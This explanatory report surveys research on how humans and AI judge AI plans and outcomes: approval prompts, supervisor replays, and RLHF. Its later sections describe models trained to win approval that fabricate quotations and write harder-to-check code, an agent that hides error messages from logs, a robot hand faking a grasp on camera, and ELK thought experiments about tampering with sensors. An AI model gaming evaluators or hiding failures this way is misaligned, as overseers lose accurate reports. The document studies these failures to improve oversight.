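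The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could typically reach the same score in less than half the computing time. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, mostly because of the expert's salary.

But directing experiments differs from predicting them, because the model sees each result before it chooses the next experiment. It can therefore recover from a bad guess, which someone approving a plan in advance cannot do. The problems also came with a score that quickly showed whether a change had helped. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld that score on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. It also doesn't show how people would perform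 without the score, because the experts always had it.

The experts were better at telling whether a result reflected a real effect or random variation. The strongest began by measuring how much the score varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another recent model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

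Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction separately by giving models a description of an experiment, along with earlier experiments from the same attempt and their scores, and asking them to predict the new score. They measured each error against the typical change from one experiment to the next, so an error of 0.5 means the prediction missed by half a typical change. Repeating the previous score gave an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because results vary randomly between runs. The best models had an average error about halfway between these two figures.

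This is better than the chance-level results from untrained models in 2025, but these models had the results of similar recent experiments, which made the task easier in one respect. No people made these predictions, so the results do not show whether models now forecast better than experts. Models have also improved slowly at prediction. On the current trend, they would close 90% of the gap around October 2030, while their efficiency at directing experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025. Much of their progress at directing experiments may therefore come from using results better rather than from predicting them.

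### Predicting results in the natural sciences

Experts in other fields also find new experiments hard to predict. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all from papers first published after March 2025. Each question describes how scientists set up an experiment and what they measured, then asks for the result. One asks whether white-faced capuchin monkeys would be more or less tolerant of each other than brown capuchins, and better or worse at solving puzzles for food. The white-faced capuchins were less tolerant and worse at the puzzles. Another asks how much a treatment would improve the healing of damaged tendons in rats.

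A separate group of experts, about three-quarters of whom had doctorates, answered about 20% of the questions correctly. They got 26% right in physics, 23% in biology and 9% in chemistry. The 15 language models scored between 14% and 26%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one of the best, did about as well as the experts in physics and biology but scored 26% in chemistry, which accounts for nearly all of its overall lead over them.

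Some of the experts may have been answering questions outside their own field. Sehwag and colleagues say they matched people to questions by specialism, but the backgrounds they list include zoology for questions on optics and quantum physics, and digital technologies in education for most areas of chemistry. If some of these people had little relevant experience, the 20% figure understates what specialists can do.

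This figure also cannot be compared directly with the 48.9% for pairs of ideas. Only 40% of the questions were multiple choice, usually with three or four options. The rest required an explanation or a number, so someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions and left the others blank would score 10% to 13% overall. Many questions also required far more detail than a person needs to approve a plan. For the rat tendons, a correct answer had to put the improvement between 4 and 6 points on a scale of tissue damage. Someone who predicted 2 points would be wrong about the size of the improvement but right that the treatment helps. As with the tank problem, the experts' false approval rate could be much lower than their error rate.

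Sehwag and colleagues also varied how much information the forecasters had. Experts answered each question twice, first from the description of the experiment alone and then with background information that other specialists had collected, mostly from earlier studies. In one example in the paper, an expert gave the same answer with the same confidence both times. The background information raised the models' accuracy by only about 3 percentage points on average, so a lack of this kind of information was only a small part of the models' difficulty. Background that the models wrote for themselves usually lowered their accuracy.

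### Knowing when an outcome is predictable

An evaluator who cannot predict most outcomes may still be useful if they know which ones they can predict. Sehwag and colleagues asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to answer each question without running the experiment. The experts' answers were correct about 5% of the time when they gave the lowest rating and about 80% of the time when they gave the highest. Their confidence and difficulty ratings also tracked their accuracy.

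The paper calls this strong calibration, although a rating of 5 does not correspond to any particular percentage. The result shows that experts could tell their better predictions from their worse ones, but it does not show that they knew how often they would be right.

The models could not do this. Their accuracy stayed at around 20% however confident they were and however predictable they judged the outcome to be. Gemini 3 Pro rated its confidence at 4.4 out of 5 on average but got only about a quarter of the questions right. The models did better on questions that human experts rated as more predictable, so the experts' ratings reflected something about the experiments themselves as well as the limits of the experts' own knowledge. An organisation could have people decide which outcomes are predictable and have a model make the predictions. However, the newest models tested date from late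 2025, and later ones may judge their own limits better.

The highest rating must have been fairly rare. Suppose a share x of the answers received it and were right 80% of the time, while all the others were right at least 5% of the time. If 20% of all the answers were right, then:

0.80x + 0.05(1 − x) ≤ 0.20, so x ≤ 0.20

Experts could have given the highest rating to at most a fifth of the questions, and probably to fewer, because they would have been right more than 5% of the time on questions with middling ratings. If an expert gave the highest rating to 10 experiments out of 100, they could expect to predict about 8 of those 10 correctly, and the other 90 would still need a trial or some other check.

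Those 10 might also be the least novel experiments. In one of the paper's examples, an expert had to predict a measurement from collisions between gold nuclei. The expert answered 0.4, the top of the accepted range of 0.25 to 0.40, and rated the question very feasible because an earlier round of the same research programme had found a value of about 0.4. Experts may be good at recognising when somebody has already done nearly the same experiment, which would help less with a plan that has no close precedent.

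It is less clear whether the experts in the other two experiments knew their limits. Wen and colleagues asked for a prediction and a reason but not for how confident the experts were, so an expert who had no idea which method would win counted the same as one who felt certain. Some reviewers of the AI's research ideas wrote in their comments that they could not predict the results. But the form required a score, and they often gave one on the assumption that the experiments would succeed. Their doubts would have been more useful if they could have answered "I can't tell" and asked for a small trial before anyone spent 100 hours on the idea.

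## People approving AI plans, and AI trained to win approval

Researchers spent about 100 hours carrying out each of the research ideas in the last section. An AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools, can book a flight in minutes. It can show the user its plan first and then ask permission before each action, which gives the user several chances to catch a mistake.

### Approving and editing an agent's plan

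He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested how well people use those chances. Their results cover 248 people recruited online who supervised an agent as it did six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. It wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action, such as buying currency or booking a hotel. The researchers chose three tasks with flawed plans and three with correct ones.

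About half the participants could edit the plan before the agent carried it out, and the rest had to accept it as it was. In each group, about half could check and correct every action, while the others let the agent run by itself. Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution. The trust figures in the table cover only the participants who could not edit the plan, because they all judged the same plan.

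| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result: no involvement | Checked actions | Edited plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 84% | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | Correct | 95% | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | Correct | 86% | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
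| Trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | – | 87% | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

On average, people trusted the flawed plans as often as the correct ones, 87% of the time, so you couldn't tell from their trust whether a plan was flawed.

The currency plan shows how a plan can look complete and still fail. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan listed both transactions in full but put them under a single main step. The agent took only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Participants had learned the one-action rule in a tutorial, and those who could edit the plan had a button to split the step in two. Even so, no more than 13% of them got the right result.

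Seeing the plan carried out helped somewhat. Among people who only watched, 89% trusted the currency plan beforehand and 52% still trusted the execution afterwards, even though the second transaction was missing every time.

The plan for the trip to Japan told the agent to show the user several itineraries and ask them to choose, but the agent usually chose the first one itself. Only the second met the user's requirements, so the trip failed for a reason that nobody could have found in the plan. Letting people check each action raised the success rate only from 6% to 23%. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, an assumption that would nearly always have been wrong on this task.

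Editing also made the correct plans worse, lowering the average score of all three on the researchers' scale of 1 to 5. In the alarm task, people who edited the plan and then let the agent run got the right result 75% of the time, compared with 95% for people who left everything to the agent. Across all six tasks, neither editing plans nor checking actions significantly changed the success rate or how well people's trust matched the results, but both made the work more demanding.

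The researchers' scores did not always predict whether a plan would work. The credit card plan lacked a step for looking up the full card number, but it still succeeded in 78% of fully automatic runs, so many of the people who trusted it were right about the outcome. The currency and Japan plans are better evidence of how often people trust plans that will fail, because both almost always failed when the agent ran alone, and more than 80% of people trusted each of them. However, two plans from an old model are not enough to estimate a general rate, and participants had no money or travel of their own at stake.

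### What approval prompts catch

Coding agents ask for approval far more often, usually one command at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most of the commands are presumably safe and users should approve them, so neither figure measures how often users approve commands they should reject.

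To measure the false approval rate, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to join a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, a false approval rate of 86.4%. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

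Suppose users approve 97% of safe commands and, like the testers, 86.4% of dangerous ones. By the rule in the first section, an approval then multiplies the odds that a command is safe by 0.97 ÷ 0.864, or about 1.12. If 1 in 100 proposed commands is dangerous, about 1 in 112 approved commands is dangerous.

The testers might have been more careful with their own code, or less careful if they had not known that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also published the result to promote a replacement for the prompts, an AI classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands. The classifier may do worse on real cases, because in Anthropic's earlier tests it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure changes.

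These commands were obviously dangerous to anyone who read them, so the study mostly measured attention. Other prompts give users too little information, even if they read closely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The reports cover only failures, so they do not show how often approval fails.

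Users seem to treat plans differently from commands. Anthropic says users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. They may be reading plans more carefully, but they may also reject a plan because it isn't what they wanted, which they can judge without knowing whether it would work. Nobody can calculate a false approval rate from this figure without knowing what would have happened if the agent had carried out the rejected plans.

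Experience does not necessarily make people more careful. The Decoder reports that, in Anthropic's usage data, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people grant more autonomy with experience. That could be sensible if they have learned which tasks the agent does well. But in He and colleagues' experiment, people with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at telling whether to trust the AI's execution.

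*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, suggests making mistakes recoverable, so that users can undo unwanted effects instead of having to foresee them. Someone still has to notice those effects, though, and only 20% of the developers in the study logged or audited what their agents did.

### Replaying a run to see whether an intervention helped

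When a supervisor changes an agent's action and the task succeeds, the agent might have succeeded anyway. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) introduces a test of whether the change caused the success. The supervisors in the test are AI models, not people.

An agent works in the simulated back office of an online shop, where it issues refunds, handles product recalls and corrects stock records. The supervisor sees each irreversible action before it happens and may replace one action per run. The test then restores the simulation to its exact state before that action and continues in two ways. In one, the agent takes the supervisor's action and carries on by itself. In the other, it repeats its original action and carries on. Each version runs five times, and the supervisor's score is the difference:

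effect of the intervention = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

The second term matters because a restarted agent can recover without help. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at a random step without changing anything, the agent succeeded 28% of the time.

In one run, a customer was owed compensation for late deliveries. The agent paid the refunds but left required information out of its email. Canale and Soulis asked 13 models to find the mistake afterwards and correct it with a single action. Seven rewrote the email so that all five continuations succeeded, compared with one in five with the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead raised the last refund from €2.66 to €12.26, and none of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five with the original refund. Five runs are too few to measure the effect of one intervention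 precisely, but a confident correction can make things worse, as it did when people edited the alarm plan.

For live supervision, Canale and Soulis used 62 runs that had failed and 25 that had succeeded, without telling the supervisors which were which.

| Supervisor | Intervened in failing runs | Intervened in successful runs | Effect on failing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | +45.5 points |
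| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | +43.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | +35.5 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | +32.9 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | +30.6 points |

The supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run and rarely in successful ones, but their interventions rescued fewer than half of the failing runs. They found it easier to recognise that a run was failing than to find an action that would save it. They also had about 17 opportunities per run to intervene, while someone approving a plan has one. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent rarely recovered from by itself, so the effects might differ for ordinary mistakes.

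Four of the supervisors also diagnosed the same failures afterwards, knowing that the runs had failed. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points this way but only 30.6 as a live supervisor, a difference too large to attribute to chance. As a live supervisor, it tended to step in early and make the agent read a document or an order, after which the agent could still repeat its mistake. A supervisor that explains past failures well may therefore not be as good at preventing new ones, although the other three models showed no clear difference between the two tasks.

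The method does not require an AI supervisor. Researchers could replay the actions that people approve or change. This would measure how much human oversight improves results and how often people notice a problem.

### Training an AI to win approval

The agents discussed so far had no particular reason to propose plans that their evaluators would misjudge. Developers may create such a reason if they train an AI on people's approvals. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which careless oversight of agents becomes part of the training data for later agents.

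*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how such training affects human evaluators. The researchers used two small language models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve coding problems. The researchers trained both further with RLHF and had people judge answers from before and after this training.

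For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on human judgements of similar answers and the other on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from different models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for coding, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

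The evaluators were 35 people with experience of reading and answering questions, and 10 students who could program in Python. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. They could run the programs and write their own tests. They did not know which version of the model had produced each answer.

| Task and training signal | False approval rate before RLHF | After RLHF | Increase |
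|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's summary are percentage points. The false approval rates rose by about 60% relative to their starting levels. Evaluators approved the models' answers more often, although the models barely became more accurate. After the first kind of training on reading questions, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than chance.

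Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The increase therefore does not come from a change in which questions the model failed. Evaluators also spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and ran slightly more tests, so reduced effort does not explain the increase either.

The programs were harder to check after training. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that a reader can inspect separately) and more tangled loops and conditions. Evaluators found them hard to follow and relied more on tests. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterwards some passed every test the evaluator wrote. In one example, the new program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the benchmark's, compared with 58% for the old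 program. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious errors that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

On the reading questions, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but did so more convincingly afterward. In one answer about academic publishing, it made up quotations containing economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The model's arguments for wrong answers also became more consistent; before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

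When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that rewarding approval, or a proxy for it, caused the problem, rather than further training itself. The programming result is less direct evidence about approval, because those models were rewarded for passing two simple tests. It shows what happens when a model learns to pass checks like the ones its evaluators use.

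These evaluators judged answers and finished programs, not plans for an unfamiliar environment. With more time, they could have checked everything by reading the whole passage or testing the program more thoroughly. Someone judging an untried plan has no result to test and might be easier to mislead, but this experiment did not measure that. The models were also much weaker than today's. A more capable model might give better answers after the same training, or it might hide its mistakes better.

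Mitchell and colleagues describe research on chatbots that supports the same conclusion. People prefer models that flatter them more, and trust them more. Researchers also found that in some real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, users' beliefs or actions became less aligned with reality, and the users rated those conversations favourably. Neither finding gives a false approval rate, but both suggest that a model trained on users' ratings could learn behaviour that makes users worse judges.

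One defence is to judge an AI's actions without reading its arguments for them. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code receives the user's requests and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because those might persuade it to approve something dangerous. When the engineers added the explanations and the output of the agent's tools, the classifier did worse on real cases of agents exceeding their instructions.

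### Choosing the best-judged of many plans

Approval can become less reliable even when the AI has learned nothing about its evaluator. Suppose an AI proposes 100 plans and the evaluator picks the one that seems best. That plan is likely to be good, but the evaluator is also likely to have overrated it.

Let the plans' true values V follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator's judged value adds a random error e, which is independent of V and has a standard deviation of σ:

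V̂ = V + e

Judged values then have a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²). The highest of 100 random draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-judged plan has an expected judged value of 2.51 × √(1 + σ²). Only part of that is real. Of the variation in judged values, a share 1 ÷ (1 + σ²) comes from true value, so one should expect a plan's true value to be that fraction of its judged value. Multiplying the two gives:

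expected true value of the chosen plan = 2.51 ÷ √(1 + σ²)

In the last column below, a plan counts as working only if its true value is at least 1, which holds for 16% of all plans.

| Standard deviation of the error (σ) | Judged value of the chosen plan | Its true value | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Nearly 100% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 84% |
| 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 41% |

Even a poor evaluator does better than picking at random, but the plan they choose is much worse than they expect. Asking for more plans helps little if σ is 3. With 10,000 plans instead of 100, the expected true value rises only from 0.8 to 1.2, while the judged value rises from 7.9 to 12.2.

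More evaluators would help more. If nine people judge every plan and their errors are independent, averaging their judgements reduces σ from 3 to 1, which raises the expected true value from 0.8 to 1.8. But if they share a false belief about the environment, as people often did in the stock-and-flow tasks, averaging does not remove the error that belief causes.

This selection effect differs from what Wen and colleagues found. In the calculation, the evaluator is still as accurate on a randomly chosen plan, and only the plan it ranks highest is likely to turn out worse than it estimated. In the experiment, evaluators judged one answer at a time instead of choosing the best of many, and they still accepted more of the wrong ones because the model's answers had changed. Selection during training can cause such a change, since RLHF reinforces whatever scores well, including answers whose mistakes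 the reward model missed, and the model then produces more answers like them.

The two effects also call for different responses. An evaluator who knows roughly how large their errors are can correct for selection by expecting less of the winning plan. That correction becomes unreliable once a model has learned which mistakes people miss, because the old error rate no longer applies. The programmers accepted 30% of the wrong programs before RLHF and 48% after it. A second opinion may not help much either, because between 71% and 90% of Wen and colleagues' evaluators, depending on the task and training signal, made more errors after RLHF than before.

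## The robot hand and the guarded vault, judged by what a camera shows

Someone who waits for a plan's results doesn't have to predict how the environment will respond, but they still have to find out how it did respond, usually from a camera, a log or a set of measurements. If something important happens out of view, they have to infer it from what they can see, and a false belief about the environment can make that inference wrong, just as it can make a prediction wrong.

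### A robot hand that only seemed to grasp

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots using an early form of RLHF. They showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which behaviour came closer to the goal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) reports that people without expertise could train agents this way by giving feedback on about 0.1% of the agents' interactions with their environment. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgements, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

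OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot whose task was to pick things up. It learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which made it look as though it was grasping the object, and the evaluators approved. They knew what they wanted and watched what the robot actually did, but a single camera gives little sense of depth, so a hand in front of an object can look like a hand around it.

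OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. But someone first had to notice that the hand was missing the object, which is easier in a simulation, where the computer stores every object's position, than in a real room. Watching the same clips more closely might not have helped the evaluators, whereas the people who judged programs in the last section could at least have written more tests.

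So unless people comparing finished runs see everything that matters, they need beliefs about the environment's dynamics to work out which hidden events could explain what they saw.

### Scoring a run after seeing part of it

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF teaches an agent when the evaluator sees only part of each run. Let G(run) be the total reward of a complete run, and let o be what the evaluator sees of it. Several different runs might have produced o, so the evaluator gives each of them a probability, B(run | o), and scores the average:

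estimated reward = Σ B(run | o) × G(run)

Of two runs, the evaluator tends to choose the one with the higher estimated reward, and does so more reliably when the difference is large. With enough comparisons, RLHF therefore favours the policy with the highest *apparent value*, which is the estimated reward averaged over the runs the policy actually produces. The evaluator here imagines only the hidden part of a real run, whereas in the first section the evaluator imagined the whole run under false dynamics.

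An evaluator who reasoned perfectly and knew both the agent's policy and the environment's real dynamics would make no error on average. They could even give correct feedback without watching the agent, by calculating what its policy should achieve. Real evaluators lack this knowledge, which is why observation matters so much.

Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF produces a policy that is not truly the best, that policy must have at least one of two faults when compared with a truly best policy. The proof assumes that a given state always looks the same to the evaluator.

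- *Deceptive inflation* means that the evaluator overestimates the agent's runs by more, on average, and that the policy's apparent value is higher.
- *Overjustification* means that the evaluator underestimates the agent's runs by less, on average, but that the policy's true value is lower.

Overjustification can do harm even though it leaves the evaluator better informed. The paper compares it to a doctoral student who spends the whole of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser proving how much work got done. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the time to discuss what to do next.

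Both faults appear in the paper's example of an agent installing software. The agent installs the drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, which lets programs run calculations on the card. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, installing CUDA successfully earns 10, and a failed CUDA installation loses 5. The evaluator sees only the log, and the agent can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of it. Suppose a failure hidden this way loses 6 points instead of 5.

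If only the drivers appear in the log, the agent may have stopped there, for a total of 1 point. Or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error, for 1 − 6 = −5. An evaluator who finds these equally likely scores the run at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. If the agent fails and lets the error show, the evaluator scores the run at 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding a failure therefore raises the agent's score by 2 points while making the real result 1 point worse.

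The table compares three policies in two situations. "Suspicion" is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the drivers.

| Policy | CUDA works 50% of the time, suspicion 50%: true value | Apparent value | CUDA works 10% of the time, suspicion 90%: true value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the drivers and stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
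| Try CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first situation, the agent should try CUDA and show any errors, but RLHF trains it to hide them, which is deceptive inflation. To remove the incentive to hide errors, the evaluator would have to believe that a log mentioning only the drivers has more than an 83% chance of concealing a failure. The evaluator puts that chance at 50%, which is far too low once the agent has learned to hide errors, because every such log from it then conceals a failure. As with the models trained to win approval, an error rate measured before training no longer applies.

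In the second situation, CUDA rarely works and the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But a suspicious evaluator will probably think the short log hides a failure. Visible errors look better to this evaluator, so the agent learns overjustification and attempts an installation that fails nine times out of ten. When CUDA works less than a third of the time, no level of evaluator suspicion leads RLHF to the best policy.

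Lang and colleagues trained agents in both situations, and the agents made the predicted choices. The evaluator was simulated, so the experiments confirm the mathematics but don't show how suspicious real evaluators are. The agents did not intend to mislead. "Deceptive" refers to the effect on the evaluator, which an agent can produce just by repeating whatever scored well.

### Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs

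Developers who knew what an evaluator believed could interpret a mistaken rating correctly. If someone approves of a robot hand in front of a ball because they think it has grasped the ball, their approval is good evidence that they want the ball grasped. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when developers can make this kind of correction.

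They consider it unrealistic that people assign probabilities to complete histories of an environment. In their model, people think about a run in terms of *features*, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Each feature is present in the run to some real degree, and the evaluator believes it is present to some degree, which may be different. The evaluator also gives each feature a weight, according to how much they like or dislike it:

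evaluator's score = Σ believed strength of each feature × its weight

true return = Σ real strength of each feature × its weight

The believed strengths can be wrong because the camera missed something or because the evaluator cannot interpret what it showed. A person may see every line of a mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. The same equations therefore apply to both information gaps and capability gaps.

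If developers know the believed strengths, they can solve the first equation for the weights and use them in the second. Suppose an evaluator cares about grasping the ball and about scratching the table. They give 10 points to a clip in which they believe the hand grasped the ball, and 7 to one in which they believe it also scratched the table. A grasp must then be worth 10 and a scratch −3, even if the hand missed the ball both times. A run that scratches the table without grasping anything should get −3, whatever the evaluator thought of it.

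But if scratches never show up on camera, the evaluator never believes there is a scratch, and developers can't learn from the evaluator's scores how much they would mind one. Lang and Forré prove that feedback determines the true return when the evaluator's beliefs, taken across everything they observe, linearly cover the combinations of features that can occur in the environment. The beliefs may be false, as long as developers know them and they vary enough to separate the features.

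The CUDA example does not meet this kind of condition, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two kinds of success are equally likely and scores the log at 11. That score is consistent with a true value of 11 for each, but also with −9 for success with error messages on and 31 with them off, since both pairs average 11. An agent trained on the second pair of values would hide its errors, even though the developers had modelled the evaluator's beliefs correctly. In four simulated tests where ordinary RLHF failed, Lang and colleagues found that building the evaluator's beliefs into training led to the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those three to luck.

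The developers must know which features the evaluator thinks in terms of, what each observation leads the evaluator to believe, and how strongly each feature is really present in every run. Only the weights on the features can be unknown. The third requirement is awkward because developers who can already measure whether the hand has grasped the ball could often just tell the evaluator.

Lang and Forré accept that nobody has a full list of the features people use, so they propose using a model that *covers* the true model of the evaluator. A model covers the true one if it can represent every combination of scores and returns that the true one allows. It may use different features, as long as weighted sums of them can reproduce the evaluator's features in a way that agrees with what the evaluator believes about each observation. If the feedback also leaves no ambiguity under the covering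 model, developers can recover the true return from that feedback. They suggest building such a model from the internal workings of a large AI model, because researchers have had some success translating those into concepts that people understand. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper is entirely theoretical.

### The SmartVault

Another option is to ask the AI about whatever the evaluator cannot see. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), examines this idea with a thought experiment about the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. The building has so many sensors and moving parts that no person knows how to operate it, so an AI chooses the actions.

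The AI contains a *predictor*, which uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. The AI then searches through many plans and carries out the one whose predicted footage people should rate highest. People can judge untried plans this way without understanding the plans or the vault, because the predictor shows them what the camera would record.

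However, the predictor shows them only what the camera will record. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera can produce the same predicted footage as one that keeps the diamond safe, so the search treats the two alike. More cameras would help, especially if they watched each other, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on staying ahead of an AI that searches for ways to satisfy every camera.

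To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account. In this sense, its internal calculations contain the information that the diamond is gone, although its output does not show this. Getting an AI to report such information is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). The ELK paper proposes adding a *reporter*, a part of the model that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the reporter answers "no", an evaluator can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

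The obvious way to train a reporter is to use easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything it does and notice any tampering. People answer questions about these runs, the reporter learns to give the same answers, and the developers hope that it will also answer truthfully about runs that people cannot follow.

But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. The predictor might record what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The direct translator uses the points to locate the diamond and answers in the person's terms. The *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the predicted footage would believe.

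| Run | Diamond really in the vault? | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy case, no theft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Easy case, obvious theft | No | No | No |
| Theft that the camera cannot show | No | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, and that case cannot appear in the training data because the people who label the data would get it wrong. If such a case were included with the wrong label, training would favour the human simulator, which reproduces people's mistakes. With perfect labels, the two reporters score the same, and nobody knows which one training would produce.

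Christiano and colleagues do not claim that the human simulator is the more likely result. They abandon a method once they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they worry that a method that works on roughly human-level AI could stop working soon afterwards, with little warning. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method is not guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail.

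### Training on thefts that fool other people

One proposed remedy is to collect harder cases. A trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool other people who are watching. The operator knows what they did, so they can label the run correctly even when the watchers are wrong.

Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses 9. A watcher thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the camera is working. A human simulator that imitates the watcher would give the same wrong answer and lose marks for it, while a direct translator would answer correctly.

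The counterexample is a reporter that checks the predicted footage for all 100 weaknesses. It still uses only human concepts, but more thoroughly than any one person, so it answers every training question as well as the direct translator does. Later, the AI finds a plan that corrupts the camera's memory through a physical effect that no person understands. The reporter finds no sign of any of the 100 weaknesses and answers that the diamond is safe.

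People might close this gap by learning the physics with help from AI assistants trained through debate or decomposition. Christiano and colleagues suppose for the sake of argument that such assistants are honest and work well. They still worry that the predictor learned by fitting enormous amounts of data, and that teaching people the same things through experiments and explanations might take far more computing power than training the predictor did. They compare this to building an AI that predicts how proteins fold and then building one that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If explanation takes much more computing power than developers have, their plans will still depend on facts nobody has explained.

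Besides improving the data, developers could reward a property that the direct translator has and the human simulator lacks. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since the direct translator gives different answers about situations that look identical on camera. The counterexample is a reporter that earns the reward by varying its answers at random.

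In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that training cannot guarantee an honest AI if it depends only on how the AI behaves, even if all the feedback is correct. Such training may instead produce an AI that gives the answers its evaluators would accept as true. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers see the same report, so they can check an answer about the temperature but not one about whether the sun was shining.

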